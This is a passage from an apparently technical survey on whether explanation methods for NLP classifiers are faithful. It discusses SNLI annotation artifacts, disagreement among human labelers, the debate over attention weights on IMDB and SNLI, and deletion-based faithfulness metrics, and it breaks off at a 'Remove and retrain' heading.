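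How good the 45.0% agreement is depends on the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the other results. If one model is right on 57.7% of the pairs and the other on 89.1%, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported 45.0%. With the lower figure, two models with unrelated errors would agree on about 44%, so the new training removed most of the agreement above that level. But a hypothesis-only model with 45.8% accuracy has missed most of the clues that a word-counting model picked up in 2018, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the normal model still uses those clues.

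### What a faithful explanation would highlight

If a classifier relies on artifacts, a faithful explanation has to show that. For example, the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" are labeled as a contradiction. A person explaining the label would probably mark "inspects" and "sleeping". But if a model has only learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction, the faithful explanation is "sleeping" alone. This looks incomplete to a human judge, as if the method had failed to account for the premise.

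The explanation looks worse when the model is wrong. Suppose the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the model still answers contradiction. Highlighting "sleeping" then seems absurd to a person because that word makes the hypothesis true, even though it is exactly what the model used.

Sometimes a model can predict the right label from an artifact instead of the words that make the label correct. Liu and colleagues give the premise "Two cats playing on the bed together" and the hypothesis "The dogs are playing on the bed". These contradict each other because the animals are cats in one and dogs in the other. But 83.2% of training hypotheses that end in "bed" are contradictions, so a model could get the answer from "bed", even though the animals are on the bed in both sentences. A judge who sees "bed" highlighted will almost certainly reject the explanation.

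These cases are the SNLI version of the "martial" example, but they are harder to interpret because artifact words are often good evidence too. Workers used "nobody" in contradictions because it does contradict captions that describe people. A judge will probably approve of an explanation that highlights "nobody", but can't tell whether the model compared the word with the people in the premise or just recognized it without using the premise. Free-text explanations have the same weakness, since a model can write a reasonable-sounding one from the hypothesis alone.

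Some artifacts can't be shown by highlighting words. If a model answers neutral because the hypothesis is 14 tokens long, every word adds to the length, but no particular word is the reason for the answer. Importance scores still rank the words, and any such ranking would be misleading.

### What hypothesis-only accuracy leaves open

All this holds only if the model being explained uses the artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot establish that, because it is a different model trained on different inputs. Its success shows that a clue to the label exists, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also points out, but a model trained on the full sentence pairs may not rely on that clue.

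Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a model that gets both sentences. They chose 300 SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote only the premises so that the correct label changed. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. Unlike masking the premise, rewriting it gives the model two ordinary sentences.

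A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before the edit. RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited pairs right, averaged over the six possible label changes, while a word-counting model that also received both sentences got 16%. So RoBERTa does use the premise, and its predictions often go against the clues in the hypothesis.

It doesn't always do so. The same RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set. The edited pairs may be harder for other reasons, but accuracy also varied a lot with the labels. It was 90% when an edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but 42% when an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Srikanth and Rudinger's summary that the models were "consistently achieving above 70%". Hypotheses that workers wrote as neutral tend to contain an added detail or purpose, and RoBERTa may have kept treating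 these as a sign of neutrality even after the premise confirmed them.

Two later papers also found that models rely on the hypothesis some of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, concludes that this reliance depends on the task and the data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa with uninformative premises. The model's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher for hypotheses from easy pairs than for those from hard pairs, on which it did worse than chance. This is compatible with Srikanth and Rudinger's results if the model uses the premise when the premise settles the label and otherwise relies on the wording of the hypothesis. In that case, the faithful explanation would differ from one pair to the next, and nobody could say in advance whether "sleeping" alone was the right explanation.

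A low hypothesis-only score is not conclusive either. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a newer dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts. But Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, had already shown that such a check can miss patterns that involve both sentences. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, if the premise had code word A, the label was entailment when the hypothesis had B, neutral when it had D, and contradiction when it had F. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, but a classifier that gets both sentences can score 100% from the code words alone.

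The real SNLI contains milder patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one additional word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of those pairs, a boy smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. The model correctly answered "contradiction" from "camera" and "crying" alone, apparently because people near cameras in the training data are usually not crying. A faithful explanation would highlight one word in each sentence, as if the model had compared them, though it never received the word "smiling".

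### Pairs without a single right label

Some pairs have no correct label, although we have treated the gold label as correct so far. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people disagreed only because they were careless, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value.

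To check, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single cluster and one that could have several, and tested both on ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The models with several clusters generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single-cluster models. Raters had split into groups on the pairs with a substantial second cluster, and new raters split the same way.

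More context did not make people agree more. In a separate experiment, the spread of the ratings grew from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could account for some of this. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than divide people into groups with different answers, and the evidence for such groups was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

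Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI development pairs for which only three of the original five labels agreed. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers two other sources. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs, or just under 4% of the whole SNLI development set.

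Some of the changes look like corrections. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Most of the original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In other cases, the additional labels did not produce a clear majority. One premise includes "a person is gliding with a huge parachute", and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of the new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

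Classifiers of the time labeled about 90% of the pairs correctly where people largely agreed, and close to 50% where people were most divided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that a BERT model trained on SNLI typically put nearly all its probability on one label, even when raters disagreed about the pair, so a researcher who reads only the model's output would not notice the disagreement.

An explanation of the parachute pair depends on the label it justifies. People who chose entailment could reasonably point to the match between "gliding" and "falling" and to the parachute in both sentences. Those who chose neutral could reasonably point to "safety", since the premise leaves open whether the person lands safely or was ever in danger. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes that systems detect such ambiguity and classify each reading separately. Each reading could then have its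 own explanation.

An explanation of a model's prediction can be faithful or unfaithful even when people disagree about the label, but then there is no single set of words that a person could call the correct explanation. In e-SNLI, which adds human highlights to SNLI, annotators marked the reasons for the label they were given. If a model answers neutral on a pair labeled entailment, its explanation can therefore be faithful, and even sensible, while matching few of the highlighted words.

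## Why the two datasets became standard, and the dispute over attention weights

IMDB and SNLI began as data for training and testing models. Researchers who study explanations adopted both datasets later, mostly for practical reasons.

### Reasons for adoption

Anyone can download IMDB and SNLI, which is not true of every dataset in this field. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, also used hospital records, which required certification in US health-privacy rules. The first author was certified and did not share the records with the other three. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, had to leave out a set of tweets about drug side effects because some were no longer available.

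Both datasets are also large enough to give fairly precise results. In Jain and Wallace's study, an accuracy of 88% on the IMDB test reviews has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points for an accuracy of 94% on their 334 newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball.

Training takes little computing time, which matters because many tests of explanations require dozens of networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that they ran about 250 training commands of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on a single graphics card. Madsen and colleagues list computing times of 5 minutes for a small recurrent network on IMDB, or 20 minutes with integrated gradients.

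The two datasets complement each other because IMDB has single long texts and SNLI has pairs of short ones. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared single-text tasks with pair tasks and found very different results for attention.

Later human annotations, such as the highlights and free-text explanations in e-SNLI, made the datasets more useful but had little influence on the dispute over attention. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) pointed out in *Staying True to Your Word* that most of the datasets in that dispute still had no human highlights.

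Once a few papers had used the datasets, comparability with earlier results gave others a further reason to use them. Jain and Wallace released their code and processed data. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same data splits and training settings, and Tutek and Šnajder kept the splits "for consistency". Madsen and colleagues reused eight of the datasets, the performance metrics and the recurrent network, and stress that this makes results in the area highly comparable.

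They are less comparable than that suggests. Tutek and Šnajder list an average IMDB review length of 234 tokens and a vocabulary of 41,919 words, against 179 tokens and 13,916 words in Jain and Wallace, so the two papers must have processed the text differently. Madsen and colleagues also swapped two of Jain and Wallace's scores when copying them, listing 78% for IMDB and 88% for SNLI instead of the reverse.

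The two tasks are less dominant in research on explanations in words. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 papers on explanations that quote the input or are newly written. Five covered sentiment analysis and three covered natural language inference, the task behind SNLI. This count is by task, so it doesn't show how many used IMDB or SNLI.

### The network that Jain and Wallace tested

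Before 2019, many papers colored the words of a text by attention weight and treated the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested whether this was justified. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. It processes a text of T words in three steps:

- The LSTM produces a hidden state hₜ for each word. This is a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the text around it.
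- The attention layer gives each hidden state a score, sₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). On SNLI, Q is a summary of the hypothesis. IMDB has no second text, so the term with Q drops out.
- The output layer takes the weighted average of the hidden states and computes the prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ), where σ turns scores into probabilities.

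The network learns v, W₁, W₂ and θ in training. Each attention weight belongs to a hidden state, and the hidden state for "was" may contain a good deal of information about "waste" a few words away, which a picture that colors the word "was" doesn't show.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other importance scores, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

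### Agreement with other importance scores

They compared attention with two other scores. The gradient score of a word is |∂ŷ/∂xₜ|, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Since xₜ is 1 for the word that is present, this score equals the absolute value of input times gradient. The leave-one-out score, a form of occlusion, is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They measured that change by the total variation distance, TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|, which for two labels is the absolute change in the probability of *positive*.

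Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the same words. It is based on the number of word pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings (C) and the number that appear in opposite orders (D). Without ties, τ = (C − D)/(C + D), so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They give an average τ for each label, and the ranges below run from the lowest of these averages to the highest.

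| Comparison | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, LSTM | 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.43 to 0.44 |
| Attention and gradients, averaging network | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The averaging network in the last row processes each word separately before taking a weighted average, so each of its hidden states contains information from only one word. On IMDB, its attention and gradient rankings agree on about 83% of pairs. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because it mixes information from different words before the attention step.

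They also report that the correlation was statistically significant for 99% to 100% of the reviews but only 46% to 57% of the SNLI pairs. Text length can explain this difference. For two unrelated rankings of n words, the standard deviation of τ is √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))), or about 0.05 for 179 words and 0.20 for 14. A τ of 0.37 is therefore more than seven standard deviations from zero on a typical review but just under two on a typical premise.

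Most words in a long review hardly affect the prediction, so their ranking by importance is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the averaging network scores much higher on the same reviews. They also found that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention. The exception is SNLI, where gradients don't agree with leave-one-out scores much better than attention does, so the case for singling out attention as the measure that disagrees is weaker there.

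The measured correlation also depends on how it is calculated. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.764 between attention and gradients for an ordinary network on SNLI, about twice the Jain and Wallace figures. The two networks classify SNLI about equally well, so the difference probably comes from the correlation measure.

Madsen and colleagues object to comparing attention weights with gradients or leave-one-out scores, because nobody has shown that those measures are faithful. Jain and Wallace had already said that they did not consider them the ground truth. The low correlation shows only that the two rankings cannot both be right, not which one is wrong.

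### Changing the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For example, in the review whose writer calls a film "a waste of time", the network puts most of its attention on "waste" and gives a 0.01 probability of *positive*. Shuffling the weights changes that probability by a median of 0.006.

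They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without moving the prediction by more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that have no words in common. For k alternative sets of weights α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾ and original weights α̂, the search maximizes

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾), subject to TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ 0.01.

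The second sum keeps the alternatives different from each other. For many texts, the search found weights almost as far from the original ones as possible. In the example review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder explain why the search succeeds so often. The output layer is linear, so the network's total score is an attention-weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone. If the states for "what", "a" and "waste" score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, any attention weights give a probability of *positive* between 0.009 and 0.011. If the scores were 0, 0 and −5, moving all the attention from "waste" to "a" would raise the probability from under 0.01 to 0.5. Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary networks often resemble the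 first case, because the LSTM spreads information about the class to the hidden states of neutral words.

They tried to prevent this by penalizing hidden states that strayed far from the embeddings of their own words. On IMDB, the F1 score fell only from 88.3 to 87.1, but the network became much more sensitive to its attention weights. Shuffling them at test time lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary network, and making them uniform lowered it by 56.2 points, compared with 10.0. Uniform weights left the penalized network with an F1 score of about 31, worse than random guessing. They probably pushed most reviews toward one label, so the drop overstates how much useful information the attention weights contained. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) similarly trains the LSTM to make its hidden states less alike.

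Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, made a smaller change by setting only the highest attention weight to zero. The decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases, on IMDB as well as on other datasets. This surprised them because their network assigned attention weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. But the decision on a redundant review, like the invented one with four negative words, would stay the same even if attention were perfectly faithful.

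People may find attention weights convincing even when the network hardly depends on them. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights in an IMDB review were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes for 84% of reviews with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but shuffling reduced the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%.

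### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights by hand for each text, which a trained network might never produce. The search is also loosely constrained. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, which must sum to one and keep one probability fixed, so they can vary in 177 independent directions. An average SNLI premise has 14 words and three labels, so two probabilities must stay fixed and the weights can vary in 11 directions.

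They also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, which Jain and Wallace had allowed for. This is a fair defense if the weights move from "dull" to "avoid" in the invented review, but a poor one if they move from "waste" to "was", because "was" is not a reason to dislike a film.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest compares the normal network with one that must give every word the same weight, both in training and in testing. They reason that if the second network does just as well, attention is unnecessary for the task, so the task cannot show whether attention explains anything. They dropped two news datasets for this reason.

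On IMDB, the F1 score was 0.902 with learned attention and 0.879 with uniform attention. The difference amounts to roughly 100 of the 4,356 test reviews, so learned attention helps only a little. Vashishth and colleagues found an even smaller difference of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy.

But one network may use attention for a task that another can do without it. When Vashishth and colleagues trained a network with normal attention and made the weights uniform only at test time, its accuracy on IMDB fell by 6.3 points. Some of this drop may have occurred because the network wasn't trained with uniform weights, but it suggests that the network relied on its attention. The uniform baseline is therefore a reason to expect little from attention on IMDB, but it cannot settle whether a particular network's weights are faithful, because faithfulness concerns the network that made the prediction.

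Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On a set of short movie-review sentences, the networks had similar attention weights. On the negative cases in a set of diabetes records, the weights differed a lot even though the test didn't search for alternatives, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

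### Attention as a guide for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful outside the LSTM. They trained a network that processes each word separately from its neighbors, and gave it fixed weights for combining the words.

| Network on IMDB | Attention weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Uniform | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Uniform | 0.863 |
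| Word by word | Learned by this network | 0.888 |
| Word by word | Taken from the LSTM | 0.905 |
| Word by word | Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain real information about which words matter. This is the paper's best evidence for attention, but it does not show that the weights are a faithful account of how the LSTM reached its own prediction. The LSTM had processed the whole review before computing its weights, so the weights could carry some of the results of that processing. In "not good", for example, the LSTM could give "good" a low weight, and the simpler network would benefit even though it never processes "not" and "good" together.

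### A trained adversary

The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test. Instead of choosing new weights for each review, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, it minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original network and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention. These are some of the results on IMDB:

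| λ | F1 of the adversary | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Difference in attention (JSD, at most 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

With λ at zero, training does not reward the second network for changing its attention weights, and they end up close to the original ones. With λ at 0.001, the weights are very different, but the network classifies reviews as well as before. Its predictions differ from the original network's by an average of 0.022, which is twice the difference with λ at zero but still very small.

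Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they argue that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy it is, since a network that has to work on every review cannot change its attention weights as freely as a search on one review can. Madsen and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that large changes in attention always affect performance, but the IMDB results do not fit that summary, at least if performance means the F1 score.

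The word-by-word network had an F1 score of 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its 0.863 with uniform weights. Yet the adversary scored 0.905 with the same setting of λ, so its LSTM must have moved the useful information into the hidden states that received attention. As Madsen and colleagues point out, this makes the adversary a different network from the original, so its behavior cannot show whether the original's attention was faithful.

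The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a picture of attention weights from an LSTM does not identify the words responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights still contain information about the words, and that the search on single texts is weak evidence against them. Like Jain and Wallace, they warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

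### Sentence pairs are a different case

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks with two labels and left natural language inference to future work, so their reply doesn't cover SNLI. The original results on SNLI also need careful interpretation, because Jain and Wallace computed attention only over the words of the premise.

A network's attention weights cannot show that it relies on an artifact in the hypothesis, such as "sleeping", because they cover only the words of the premise. The correlations of about 0.4 on SNLI therefore compare two rankings of the premise words only.

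Vashishth and colleagues used the same design and concluded that attention is more meaningful for sentence pairs than for single texts. Uniform attention lowered their network's accuracy by 41.8 percentage points on SNLI, compared with 0.8 on IMDB, and shuffling the weights lowered it by about as much. They argue that attention on a single text works only as a gate, which lets some hidden states through more than others, whereas on pairs it also depends on the second text.

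The drop in accuracy on SNLI, from 75.7% to 33.9%, has a simpler explanation. In the network as described, the hypothesis affects the output only through the attention weights, so making the weights uniform removes its influence completely. Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so the premise alone gives almost no information about the label, and accuracy fell to about what guessing would give. The result shows that the weights carried information from the hypothesis, but not that the premise words with the highest weights were the reason for the label.

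A network could even use its attention weights as a code. It might detect "sleeping" in the hypothesis and put all its attention on the last word of the premise, a pattern from which the output layer has learned to predict contradiction. A picture of the weights would then highlight the last word, whatever it was.

A result from Madsen and colleagues points this way. They trained a network of this design on SNLI with every premise word masked, and it still scored 67%. If the hypothesis can affect the output only through the attention weights, as their description also implies, the network must have encoded its prediction in how it distributed attention over the identical masks.

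Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried to extend the trained adversary to SNLI and question answering. They report that it did not produce different attention weights on these tasks, but give no figures or settings. Attention may be harder to manipulate on paired inputs, which would make sense if it is the only route from the hypothesis to the output, or the training method may have needed adjusting. On IMDB, their adversary worked much as it had for Wiegreffe and Pinter.

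They also measured how much information each hidden state contains about the network's output. An LSTM with this type of attention usually gave the most weight to the most informative states, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 across datasets. To test whether the attention layer was responsible, they held the attention weights fixed while training the rest of the network. The correlation fell by 1.70 on a set of artificial questions, but by only 0.16 on IMDB and 0.07 on SNLI. On these two datasets, the LSTM seems to have moved the information to the states that already had the most weight. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that attention finds the important states, and it does not show which words the information came from.

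### From one attention layer to many

Most of this work concerns small recurrent networks, which larger models have since replaced. BERT and later language models are transformers, which have many layers of attention, each with several parts called heads that compute their own weights. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling BERT's attention weights substantially reduced its performance even on single texts, which was not the case for the LSTM. But a model can depend on its attention weights even when they are hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of their tests of RoBERTa because there is no single accepted way to turn the weights of all the heads into one score per word. For the LSTM, they used a test that retrains the network after masking words, and found attention among the more faithful methods on both IMDB and SNLI.

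Some researchers have tried to make attention easier to interpret by making it sparse, so that most weights are zero. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found that this did not help, because hidden states were only weakly related to the words in the same positions. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the 2021 experiments included IMDB, and sparse attention agreed less with other importance scores than ordinary attention did.

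Researchers have continued to study sparse attention, but for a different purpose. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse without worsening its predictions, so that researchers can trace a computation through fewer heads. It warns against treating the result as a complete explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still describes ordinary transformer attention as diffuse and hard to interpret.

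Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the original question on models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention these received by 16% to 24%. This had no clear effect on GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, seemed to harm a larger one, and had mixed effects on a fourth model that roughly canceled out. They conclude that such words matter through the information in their hidden states rather than through how much attention they receive. The evidence is still limited because the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters and they confirmed the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

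## Deleting the words an explanation calls important

If a word caused a prediction, deleting it should change the classifier's output. This deletion test works with any classifier and any method that ranks words. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for the test that are now standard.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be a text, r the words an explanation picks from it, and m the probability the classifier gives to the label it predicted for x.

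comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the classifier should lose confidence when the important words are deleted. Sufficiency should be low, because it measures the confidence lost when only those words remain.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot is silly but the cast is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of *positive*. One explanation marks "wonderful" as important, and another marks "cast".

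| Explanation | Probability without the word | Probability with only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| "cast" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The first explanation is better on both scores. Its sufficiency is below zero because the classifier is more confident about "wonderful" alone than about the whole review, which also contains "silly".

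An explanation can also do well on one score and badly on the other. In the earlier review with four negative words, an explanation that picks only "awful" has a fairly good sufficiency of 0.12 but a comprehensiveness of 0.002, because the other three words keep the probability high. Picking all four raises comprehensiveness to 0.50. It cannot go higher, because that classifier still gives each label a probability of 0.50 when no evidence is left.

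Most methods rank all the words, so someone has to choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. These are their averages for classifiers that combine BERT with a recurrent network:

| Method | Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness | Movie Reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
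| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On Movie Reviews, all three methods clearly beat random scores. On e-SNLI, attention does worse than random scores on sufficiency, and gradients do barely better than random. DeYoung and colleagues list an average length of 16 tokens for e-SNLI, so the top 1% or 5% comes to less than one word and the top 10% to one or two. Much of this score therefore depends on how the classifier labels sentence pairs with almost no words left, and it is not obvious what those labels mean.

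### One-word hypotheses

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened SNLI hypotheses with a procedure called *input reduction*, leaving the premises intact. The procedure deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance scores, and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible result, they also tried deleting other low-ranked words.

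On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained. In one pair, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicts contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When only "dancing" remains of the hypothesis, the model still predicts contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, although the people in the premise are dancing too. With the premise unchanged, "dancing" has a sufficiency of 0.27, a fairly good score for a word that does not justify the prediction.

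Feng and colleagues also gave the shortened pairs to crowd workers. The workers' accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on entailments and from 76% to 61% on contradictions, but only from 55% to 53% on neutral pairs. They conclude that the shortened pairs lack the information to support any label, and that the model is overconfident on nonsensical input.

The figures don't quite support the first half of this claim. If the workers had learned nothing from the fragments, their accuracies on the three labels would add up to 100%, whichever labels they preferred. They add up to 141%, so some of the fragments must contain clues to the label, probably annotation artifacts such as "sleeping".

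A further experiment better supports the claim that the model is overconfident. Feng and colleagues trained the model further to be as unsure as possible about the fragments. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at 85.7%, but the average fragment grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on real sentences but respond differently to fragments, and ordinary training does not determine which response is right.

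### What a gap means to a classifier

The usual objection to deletion is that a text with words deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may drop because the text is strange, not because those words are missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is not quite right. They argue that, for one particular trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if such texts were familiar means asking about a different model.

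Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the score also depends on how the model responds to the gap left by a deleted word. If the model wasn't trained on text with gaps, that response depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

One example is a BERT model trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance to the rating, a researcher replaces the word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word, and subtracts the new output from the old one. If the model gives "superb" a 0.98 probability of *positive* and gives the mask 0.50, the importance of "superb" is 0.48. Another training run on the same dictionary could produce a model that gives the mask 0.90 instead, which would reduce the importance to 0.08. The dictionary contains no masks,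 so the training data doesn't determine which importance is correct.

Researchers can also remove words in several ways. Hase and colleagues compared five on SNLI and on a set of short movie-review sentences, SST-2. They replaced random words with a mask, cut them out, set their embeddings to zero, blocked all attention to them, or averaged over replacements suggested by a language model. Masks and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the next best option by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. Averaging over suggested replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. A suggested replacement can read naturally and still change the correct label, so it is doubtful that the accuracy lost with this method is a sign of unfamiliar input, as Hase and colleagues assume.

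Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words as well, by adding a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. They then used SNLI to test explanations of BERT models trained with and without these copies. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

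| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors looks for a few words that almost always determine the prediction. Its sufficiency is 32 points better than that of integrated gradients for ordinarily trained models, but only 2 points better, which is within the margin of error, for models trained on text with gaps. Testing only the ordinary models would have shown a large advantage that depends on how those models respond to gaps. The two columns describe different models, though, so some of the change could be a real difference in which words they use.

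Random search tries up to about 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. On the ordinary models, it found fragments that made the model slightly more confident than the whole pair did. It beat LIME on both scores, and only a more systematic search that Hase and colleagues designed did better. Anyone who defines a good explanation by these scores should search directly for the best-scoring words. Hase and colleagues recommend this only for models trained with gaps.

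### Remove and retrain

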